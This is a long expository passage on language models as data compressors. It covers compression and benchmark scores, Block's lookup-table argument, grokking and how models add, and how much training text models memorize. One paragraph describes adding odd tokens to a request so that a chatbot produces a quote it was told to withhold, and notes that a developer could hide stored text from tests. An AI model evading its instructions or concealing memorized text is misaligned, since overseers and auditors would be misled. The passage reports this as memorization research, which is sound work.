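Prequential coding does not count the weights. Delétang and colleagues note that the total is then the accumulated loss plus the size of the training program. They cite a 2018 paper by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, who found that prequential coding gives much better compression for networks with more weights than their data seem to justify.

nncp compresses short files poorly. On the 152 kilobytes of *Alice*, it needs 3.96 bits per byte, worse than gzip. Its rate falls to about 1.19 on 100 MB and 0.86 on the gigabyte, as the extra bits it uses while learning are spread over more text.

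The two ways of counting probably give similar results for OLMo 3. Training stopped just short of one full pass through the data, so the loss on each new batch is close to the length of a prequential code for that batch. The prequential code does not have to include the 64 GB of weights, but it encodes the text with the partly trained model, which takes more bits than the finished model would. Its total is smaller only if the average loss over the whole run exceeds the final loss by less than about 0.065 nats per token. The gap may well be larger than that, because the network starts by predicting almost at random among some 100,000 tokens.

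When a model trains on about 170 tokens per weight, its weights are a small part of the total code length, so prequential coding, which avoids sending them, can save little. Delétang and colleagues counted Chinchilla's weights against a single gigabyte of data, which gave 70 weights for every byte. With so many weights per byte, whether the model compresses the data depends on the method of counting.

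Prequential coding is also impractical at this scale. To decode the text, the receiver would have to repeat the whole training run exactly, including every rounding error. OLMo 3's pre-training took about 44 days on as many as 1,024 graphics processors.

### Training as lossy compression

Many researchers describe training itself as lossy compression, since the weights alone can't reproduce the text. Conklin's essay for a general audience, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, argues that a model has to forget because tens of terabytes of text don't fit into gigabytes of weights. Training drops whatever doesn't help predict the next token, much as an MP3 file drops sounds that people can't hear. Conklin thinks this forces the model to abstract, because things that play similar roles in prediction end up close together inside it.

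The research behind the essay tests a narrower claim. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured what a model's internal values retain about the text it is currently reading. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers. The researchers estimated two quantities in bits:

- How much the numbers reveal about the token just read, which they call complexity.
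- How much the numbers reveal about the next token, which they call expressivity.

A model that represents "sofa" and "couch" almost identically mostly loses the distinction between the two words, but it loses very little information that would help predict the next word. Its complexity (the information it keeps about the input) falls, while its expressivity (the information it keeps about what follows) stays about the same. The researchers divide expressivity by complexity and call the ratio optimality. In the ideal case, every bit retained about the input is also a bit about what follows, so the ratio is at most 1. They note that this bound is generally looser than the true theoretical limit.

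They estimated the bits by keeping only the direction of each list of numbers, grouping the directions by their closeness to randomly chosen reference directions, and comparing how widely the directions were spread across the groups overall with how widely they were spread for each token. They used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and repeated the analysis for short sequences of tokens.

They followed OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, through training, using intermediate versions its developers released. In the 7-billion-weight version, the internal values first became more informative about the next token. Then, at about the time the loss levelled off, they lost information about the input and moved towards the ceiling. The 32-billion-weight version did much the same. The smallest version, with 1 billion weights, completed the first phase but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from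 the ceiling.

The smallest model compressed worst. This is a problem for Hinton's account, in which a shortage of connections pushes a network to encode many things through one shared structure. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum number of weights to compress data of a given complexity. But the result doesn't refute Hinton, because they measured how the network represents text while processing it, not how it stores facts in its weights.

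For the same reason, it doesn't show that forgetting forces abstraction. A network short of space could lose information by merging similar cases, as Conklin describes, or by storing one document in a hundred word for word and dropping the rest. Most of the information Conklin and colleagues found in the internal values also concerned the last few tokens, so it wasn't a summary of the internet.

They then compared 47 open models from six families on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. Models that compressed the web text closer to optimally tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.52, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38 with scores, and expressivity alone had essentially none. Optimality didn't predict how well models followed instructions.

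The correlation was stronger, at 0.76, for a measure of how clearly a model's internal values distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. Conklin and colleagues found that later training can increase this information about preferences while barely changing complexity. So a model's scores may depend more on what information it retains than on how efficiently it retains it.

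### Do better compressors score higher?

The strongest evidence for a link between compression and ability comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, code and mathematics papers. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. All the models had the same context limit, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

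Models' average scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93, and typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The link held across companies, tokenizers and network designs, and within each of the three subject areas. It was much weaker when the compressed text didn't match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages.

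Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues found signs that, during training, the models had seen the test questions or the practice problems that come with them. They left Qwen out when fitting the line for mathematics. DeepSeek's programming models also scored consistently above the line, perhaps because of specially chosen training data, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. Both cases suggest that the choice of training data can raise a score without a matching gain in compression.

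The 2025 paper *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* questions whether a result for ordinary language also holds for program code, which has strict rules and explicitly defined building blocks.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment on training window length is a more direct exception. Test scores peaked with a window of about 2,000 tokens, but prediction on separate test texts was best at about 8,000. Between those lengths, better prediction went with worse scores. The networks were small, and the tests used short questions, which may favour training on short windows.

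In current systems, much of the improvement comes after pre-training. OLMo 3's 32-billion-weight base model solved 43.8% of MATH, a set of competition problems, while the version Ettinger and colleagues trained further to reason step by step solved 96.2%. The testing conditions differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the later training. That training aims at solving problems, and Huang and colleagues warn that models trained this way stop being good compressors of arbitrary text. A straight line fitted to base models can't account for these gains.

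### What the correlation leaves open

Huang and colleagues didn't count the weights, arguing that their size becomes negligible over enough text. But their three collections of text total only about 330 million characters, and counting a model with 7 billion weights would add about 14 GB to the compressed size. Had they counted the weights, the larger models would have looked like the worst compressors by far. Their result therefore links prediction to test scores but provides little evidence about total description length.

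A correlation across models also can't settle step 4, the claim that capturing the regularities of the world amounts to understanding it. The 31 models could fall on the same line whether they understood a great deal or nothing, because more weights and training data would improve both their scores and their prediction of ordinary text in either case. Even if each model got its score only by matching questions to similar ones in its training data, models with more weights and more data would find more matches.

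The benchmarks also test only competence, not whether a language model has an internal model of its subject or could explain it. Even for competence, an average score on familiar kinds of questions is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new cases.

Queloz and Beckmann think even a ZIP program is sensitive to some kind of structure, since it finds repeated strings. The number of bits saved doesn't show which structure a model has found. A model that follows the clues in a detective novel could compress it to the same number of bits per character as a model that knows the stock phrases.

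## Can a system that answers from a stored table be compact?

A lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation couldn't fit inside a language model, or even inside the universe. Its size matters for the argument from prediction because such a table could predict perfectly without containing any regularities. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about such machines long before language models existed.

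### Block's machine

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that someone could in principle build a machine that stores a response to everything a judge might type. It would pass Turing's imitation game without thinking in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) developed this idea into an argument against defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

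Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" argues against the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Block imagines a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

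The machine satisfies the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking when it wrote the list. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he plays chess well.

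One might object that any program's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it. He also doesn't require a machine to think as people do, since Martians with very different inner workings could be intelligent. He objects to the table because its processing is too elementary, and a table that arose by cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent. He admits that he can't say what richer processing consists of. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the table machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

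A similar table could do a language model's job if it listed the right probabilities for the next token after every possible passage. No predictor could achieve a lower loss, so the table's only disadvantage would be its size.

### How big the table would be

Suppose a table covers every passage of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000 possible passages of one token, 50,000² of two, and 50,000^1000 of 1,000. Since 50,000 is about 10^4.699, the table needs about 10^4699 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

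A table that leaves out gibberish is still too large. If English carries about 1 bit per character and a token has four characters, there are about 2^4000, or 10^1204, typical passages of 1,000 tokens. For his own machine, Block assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1500 conversations. He notes that a branching tree would avoid much duplication, because conversations that start alike would share their beginning. If the tree stores one reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, so the total falls to about 10^750.

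An actual language model has much less room. The weights of the larger OLMo 3 model take up 64 GB, or about 2^39 bits. If text has an entropy of 1 bit per character, there are about 2^39 typical passages of 39 characters, or about eight words. A table the size of the weights could not cover passages longer than that, even with only one bit per entry.

### Adding compression to the Turing test

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, responded to such counterexamples by requiring that the machine hold a conversation and also have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. Block's table fails this requirement because it compresses nothing. Mahoney proposed in 1999 to replace the conversation with a compression test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, drew on "compression-enhanced Turing tests" in designing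 a test that could apply to any person, animal or machine.

The 1998 version of Dowe and Hajek's paper calls the extension "non-behavioural" in its title. This is a partial concession to Block, because passing then depends on what is inside the machine. The compactness requirement also has to be relative to the range of subjects, since a gigabyte is compact for a program that can discuss anything but enormous for one that only tells the time.

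In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) argues that a judge can establish through conversation alone that a machine is compact. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but asks what passing the Turing test would show about a machine that physically exists.

His argument begins with random sampling. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random hit the red part of a board, the red part probably covers more than half of it. Similarly, suppose a judge draws questions at random from all possible questions, and the machine answers three quarters of them sensibly. If it could answer no more than half of all questions sensibly, its chance of doing this well would be at most about 1 in 500 with 100 questions, and about 1 in 10^27 with 1,000.

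A machine could easily store answers to 100 particular questions, but its builders don't know which ones the judge will draw. To pass by memory, it would need stored replies to a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of length. Shieber calculates how long a conversation has to be before no physical memory could hold the table. To find the most the universe could store, he assumes that each of the smallest volumes physics allows holds one bit, and uses a generous estimate of the universe's volume. After rounding up by 16 orders of magnitude, he gets 10^200 bits, or about 2^670.

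At Shannon's rough figure of 1 bit per character, a memory of that size covers conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. A stricter physical limit, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, lowers the storage to about 10^120 bits and the conversation to about 80 words. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, conversations of 800 words would be enough to exhaust it.

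The main weakness is the assumption that questions are random. Real judges tend to ask familiar things, and a designer with limited memory would store replies to those. Shieber notes that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers could expose a machine much faster than random sampling would. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, so some other objection to the Turing test might still succeed.

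### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large. He replied that a definition is supposed to hold in every possible case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, however impractical. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the machine's tapes could fit into a volume the size of a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds whatever matter is made of. That makes the machine physically impossible but not inconceivable, so Block's argument against the definition still works.

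The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring that the machine avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition was unclear. If it forbids all exponential growth, it may exclude people, whose methods may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes. If it forbids only growth that outruns the available resources, a cleverly shortened table may satisfy it.

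Block is right about definitions, but the argument from prediction is an inference about programs that people have actually built, all of which are subject to physical limits. Sutskever can agree with Block that understanding depends on a program's inner workings, and use the program's size as evidence about them.

### Replacing a table with a rule

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a rule that replaces a table. The computer scientist Hector Levesque uses it to answer the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without knowing the language. In Levesque's version, a person who can't add has to give the total of twenty ten-digit numbers. One conceivable book has ten billion chapters, one for each value of the first number, each with ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the answers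 at the end. The reader would give correct totals without learning to add. But the book would need 10^200 entries, as many as there are bits in Shieber's generous estimate for the universe. Levesque concludes that nobody could actually produce the right answers without the appropriate mental qualities.

The table for adding only two numbers also grows quickly:

| Digits in each number | Sums to store | Size of the table |
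|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 kB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 22 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 2.6 TB |
| 10 | 10^20 | 430 million TB |

A table of the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers would take up a third of the space in OLMo 3's weights, and a table for six-digit numbers would need forty times the space of the whole model. Order doesn't affect the total, so storing each pair once would halve either table. A program that adds column by column and carries takes a few hundred bytes and works for numbers of any length.

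Children learning addition at school memorise a table of the hundred sums of two single digits. The rule for carrying lets them use this table to work out any sum. A compact method can therefore contain stored answers, as long as each answer is useful in many cases.

Ted Chiang's 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, applies this idea to language models. Chiang imagines a text file with a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it, he says, would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. He notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, nearly always got two-digit sums right but was correct only about 10% of the time with five-digit numbers. The web contains many explanations of carrying, but the model evidently hadn't learned to apply them. Chiang concludes that it had only a superficial approximation of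 arithmetic.

Some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic came from the way it read and wrote numbers. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), note that it read 940 as one token but split 941 into 9 and 41. It also had to write the first digits of an answer before the last ones, although a carry from the last digits can change the first. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000.

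A calculator would have been worth including in the shortest description of the web. A 300-byte program takes 2,400 bits and saves about 17 bits each time it supplies the answer to a five-digit sum, so it would save more bits than it takes up after fewer than 200 sums. But a rule that would save bits once complete may be hard to reach through the small adjustments that training makes. GPT-3's failures at arithmetic are evidence that a good compressor can miss a regularity that takes very few bits to describe.

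Chatbots no longer fail at sums like these. They can write out the intermediate steps, working out the carries from right to left before they state the answer, and many can also write and run a short program. That program does the job of Chiang's calculator, but it is outside the weights. A correct answer to a long sum is therefore weak evidence of what the weights contain, so researchers have looked inside the networks.

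### From storing sums to finding a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how one small network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 after a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained repeatedly on 30% of them.

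The network soon got the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had stored the answers. After thousands more passes through the training sums, it got almost all of the unseen ones right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network treats each number as an angle. One can picture a dial with 113 marks, where adding two numbers means turning the dial by one amount and then the other. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with the school identity

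cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives every candidate answer c a score that depends on the cosine of the angle between c and a + b. The score is highest when the two coincide. With a single dial, the runner-up scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, which is hardly a difference. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

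The network learned the rule gradually, before its performance on new sums jumped. In the main run, it spent roughly the first 1,400 passes storing examples, built the rotation method over the next 8,000 while still relying on the stored answers, and lost those answers over about 5,000 more. Performance on new sums rose sharply only in this last period. The researchers attribute the loss of the stored answers to a training penalty on large weights, since the rotation method gets the same sums right with smaller weights.

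Hinton's idea is that a shortage of connections forces a network to find shared structure. The network in this experiment had no such shortage. It had over 200,000 weights, while a complete table of the answers would take only about 87,000 bits. It had room for the table but found the rule because the penalty favoured it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report from other experiments on grokking that a network's complexity, measured by its description length or similar quantities, rises while it memorises and falls just as it begins to generalise. The number of weights stays the same throughout, so the change would not show in the file size.

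The result shows that training can replace stored answers with a rule, but not how often this happens in a language model. Modular addition is perfectly regular, and the small network was trained on the same few thousand sums many thousands of times, whereas OLMo 3 made slightly less than one pass through most of its training text.

### How large models add

Larger models seem to use a mixture of methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimates the total, and another finds the last digit using what amounts to a small table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of 88 to 97 leaves only 95.

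The last-digit table seems to be quite general, since part of it also became active in text that didn't pose a sum, such as when the model had to predict the year a numbered journal volume appeared. But when the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation came from what people write about addition and didn't match how the model had computed the sum. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the model had competence and some inner organisation without a correct explanation of either.

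Other studies find both rotations and shortcuts. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) examined three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The helix circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 while moving steadily in one direction. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the position along the helix gives the rough size. To add two numbers, the models combine the two helices much as the small network combined its angles.

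Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe similar models as using a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or a number that leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most support. On their account, the models neither remember the sums nor follow one general procedure. The two descriptions may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 10 could be reading one position on a dial. Both studies used short sums that the models had to answer at once, so they don't cover systems that write out their working.

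### Between the full table and the rule

Block saw that a machine needn't store every conversation. Since real people get bored, misread things and ramble, he suggested that a hybrid with relatively few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. He had in mind the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for keywords, so a remark about the user's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. This small program has a reply to anything, but nobody would credit it with understanding the conversation.

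Recombining stored pieces also saves a lot of space. A program with 1,000 openings, 1,000 middles and 1,000 endings that fit together stores 3,000 pieces and can produce a billion replies. Most of those replies would be new, so a small program that gives new replies could still work this way. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that relatively simple, specialised programs can also cheat intelligence tests designed for people.

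Millière and Buckner proposed in a 2024 paper that Block's table be treated as the hypothesis that evidence about language models has to refute. In their 2026 survey, they consider its literal form refuted, because the models produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They take more seriously the sceptics who say that models interpolate, handling cases close to the ones they have stored and failing further away. These sceptics point out that performance can collapse when a task is superficially reworded.

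Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to such designs, because they need far less than an exponential amount of memory. A short total description shows that the stored pieces apply to many cases on average, but not how many cases each one applies to. In arithmetic, for example, a stored sum answers one question, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps with several thousand, and a table of last digits helps with every sum.

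Longer addition problems can show whether a system carries or combines a rough estimate with the last digit. Carrying works the same way for numbers of any length, but the other method works only if the estimate narrows the total to ten candidates. That is easy when the total is about 100, but a total of about a million requires an estimate accurate to one part in 100,000.

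## How much of their training text do language models store word for word?

A language model can't store most of its training text word for word, because its weights are far too small. OLMo 3's weights take up 0.3% as much space as its training text, so it can probably store less than 1% of that text. But 1% of several trillion tokens is as much text as hundreds of thousands of novels. In 2025 researchers recovered a nearly complete copy of a Harry Potter novel from an open-weight model.

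### Tests for stored passages

Researchers usually test whether a model has stored a passage of its training text word for word by giving it the first 50 tokens, letting it continue with the most probable token each time, and checking whether the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. A passage fails this test even if the exact text was the model's second most probable continuation.

A finer version of the test measures how often a model would produce the passage in ordinary use, when it picks each token at random according to its probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens gives the answer without running the model thousands of times. If each token has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, which is about once in 200 attempts.

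A model that assigns a probability of 0.5% to a 50-token passage can encode it in about 7.6 bits. At a loss of 2.89 bits per token, a plausible figure for a model like OLMo 3, 50 tokens of ordinary prose take about 145 bits. Either the weights hold nearly all the information in the 7.6-bit passage, or that passage was unusually easy to predict.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test based on compression. The test looks for the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model produce a passage exactly, and counts the passage as stored if the prompt has fewer tokens than the passage. If a few tokens bring back a long passage, the rest of the information must have come from the weights. The search program starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to try to produce the passage. If it succeeds,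 it tries a prompt one token shorter. If it fails, it tries one five tokens longer.

The test is hard to evade. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chatbot to abstain from giving famous quotes. It refused an ordinary request for one, but produced the quote when they added a few odd tokens to the request. A developer could use a similar instruction to pass the prefix test and make a model seem free of stored text, though the text would still be in the weights.

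However, the test can also succeed on text that the model could not have stored. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B to repeat the test's success on a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model to produce a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. This is probably possible because the test counts tokens instead of bits. The search for a prompt can use any of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, so each prompt token can carry up to 15 bits, while a token of prose takes about 3 bits to encode. In principle, a ten-token prompt could therefore encode an unseen sentence of 50 tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues did find that texts posted after a model's training generally had low compression ratios, so the test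 has some value on average, but a single success is weak evidence that the model stored the text.

### Separating storage from easy prediction

Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training text and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both equally well. The model could copy a passage from the prompt without having stored it, so someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken copying for storage.

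The cleanest way to measure how much of a passage a model has stored is to train the model twice, once with the passage and once without it, and compare how well the two versions predict it. That takes too much compute for large models, so researchers look for comparisons that need less. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's code length for a passage with that of a reference model trained on much more text of the same kind. Only the bits that the model saves beyond the reference count as storage of that passage. In the paper's example, a training document gives the value of 2^100, and those digits should not count as stored if the model can work them out by arithmetic.

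Cooper and colleagues instead compare training passages with similar unseen ones. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training text ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Given 50 tokens of a training passage, OLMo 2's 32-billion-weight version reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. The rate for the unseen passages, allowing for sampling error, was 1.84%. So about a quarter of the apparent storage could equally have been ordinary prediction.

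With 50-token continuations, the rates of word-for-word matches were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones. The 0.04% came from a single supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training text in some form. Longer matches are therefore rarer but much better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for counting short matches without a comparison to unseen text.

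Morris and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion. They trained models on 64-token pieces of web text, after removing duplicates, and measured how often the models could complete a piece from its beginning. As the training set grew, this rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen pieces. In their setting, the remaining successes came from prediction rather than memory. Cooper and colleagues object that near copies of the "unseen" text may have been in the training set, and that the result for one procedure cannot be generalized to others. The two results are compatible if models mainly store text that occurs many times, because Morris and colleagues had removed the duplicates.

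### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues measured storage directly by training networks on unpredictable data. The networks had the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with between about 100,000 and 20 million weights. The data consisted of 64-token strings, with every token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704, and no string helps predict another. To find how many bits a network had stored, the researchers subtracted the code length of all the strings under the trained network from the strings' original information.

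As Morris and colleagues added training strings, the number of bits a network stored rose to a ceiling proportional to the network's size, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network of 6.86 million weights, for example, held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The weights were 16-bit numbers, so most of their bits held none of the data. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because training doesn't always find the best possible weights.

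Others have reached lower figures with different data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they could reproduce. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), required networks to learn random facts without error, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an experiment with random labels that follows the method of Morris and colleagues.

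| Work | What the networks stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | about 3.6 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Facts in invented biographies | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |

Some of the spread comes from training. According to Basareh and colleagues, the models in *Physics of Language Models* stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

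Basareh and colleagues dispute that storage grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They blame earlier results on short training and poorly chosen training settings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one such result, an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to learn all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. Basareh and colleagues searched for the best settings for each network and showed it every fact up to 40,000 times. They found that the number of facts a network could store grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it.

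That seems to get around any limit on storage only because the count leaves out most of the weights. The network that learned the largest set, 49,920 facts, had only 4,617 weights outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The facts carried about 700,000 bits. At 16 bits each, those 4,617 weights could have held fewer than 74,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table, which made up 99% of the network. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the weights, capacity levelled off at just over 2 bits per weight.

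Another of their results concerns whether networks store data or find regularities in it. Some of their data followed rules, such as that if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A. With well-chosen training settings, networks needed fewer weights to learn these facts than to learn random facts. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, networks needed as many weights as if the facts had been unrelated. A network can therefore miss a simple regularity because of its training settings, even if using that regularity would save space.

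Morris and colleagues also varied the amount of real text. When the training set fit within a network's capacity, the network learned it without getting better at predicting new text. The loss on new text started to fall only when the training set exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the network having to share information between passages when it lacks room for every one. This supports Hinton's premise about limited capacity, although the small network that learned modular addition found a rule without being short of capacity.

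### The largest share a model could store

The capacity per weight sets an upper limit on how much of its training text a model could store. Suppose a model has P weights that hold c bits each, and its training text has N tokens that carry h bits each on average. The weights hold at most cP bits. Storing M tokens word for word takes about hM bits, so M can't be larger than cP/h. Dividing by N gives the share of the text:

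storable share ≤ cP / (Nh)

The limit follows from the same counting argument used for lossless codes. With cP bits, a model can distinguish at most 2^(cP) texts, and there are about 2^(hM) typical texts of M tokens.

For OLMo 3's larger version, P is 32 billion and N is 5.5 trillion. The other two values are less certain, so the table includes several possibilities. The lower value of h, 2.2 bits per token, is the 0.55 bits per byte that Badger and Neligeorge cite for one of the strongest models, converted at four bytes per token.

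| Bits per weight (c) | Bits per token (h) | Storable tokens | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.89 | 22 billion | 0.4% |
| 3.6 | 2.89 | 40 billion | 0.7% |
| 3.6 | 2.2 | 52 billion | 1.0% |
| 16 | 2.89 | 177 billion | 3.2% |

The last row assumes that every bit of every weight holds training text and none holds grammar, facts or anything else, so the real share must be well below that. The figure doesn't depend on any experiment about capacity.

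If OLMo 3 divided 3.6 bits per weight evenly over its training text, each token would get 0.02 bits, and a 50-token passage would get about 1 of the 145 bits it needs. The model therefore stores almost nothing specific to an average passage. Morris and colleagues similarly predict that tests that use a model's loss on a passage to guess whether it trained on that passage do no better than chance on the average passage once the model has more than about 100 training tokens per weight. OLMo 3 had about 170.

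By this calculation, at least 96% of the training text isn't in the weights word for word, so a large language model must predict that text in some other way. It therefore can't be mainly a copy of its training text or a smaller version of Block's table.

But 40 billion tokens is about 400,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. Storing one of these novels would take the capacity of about 80,000 weights, or one in every 400,000 of OLMo 3's weights. The limit therefore gives no reason to doubt that a model has stored a particular book, poem or web page.

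The same goes for exam questions. A test with 10,000 questions and worked answers of 300 tokens each comes to 3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what OLMo 3 could store. If the questions were in the training text, researchers can't tell from the size of the weights whether the model worked out its answers or recalled them. To find out, they have to change the questions or find new ones.

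The limit also applies only to distinct text. A second copy of a passage takes no extra space, so a model that stores a page once has stored every copy of it, even if the page appears 1,000 times in the training text. For a collection with many duplicates, the share of tokens a model can store could be considerably larger than the share in the table.

### What researchers have recovered

The most detailed work on books is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. They gave each model 50-token excerpts, starting every ten characters through each book, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50 tokens. They counted a passage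 as stored if that probability was at least 0.1%, meaning the model needed at most 10 further bits to reproduce the 50 tokens.

Most models had stored little or nothing of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had stored about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3. But the share varied widely from book to book. The model had stored about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. It had stored less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

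Some stored text could be extracted only with more context. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the recovered share of the book rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the 800 tokens before each passage instead of 50. When they ran the method on books published in 2025, after the model was trained, nothing came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

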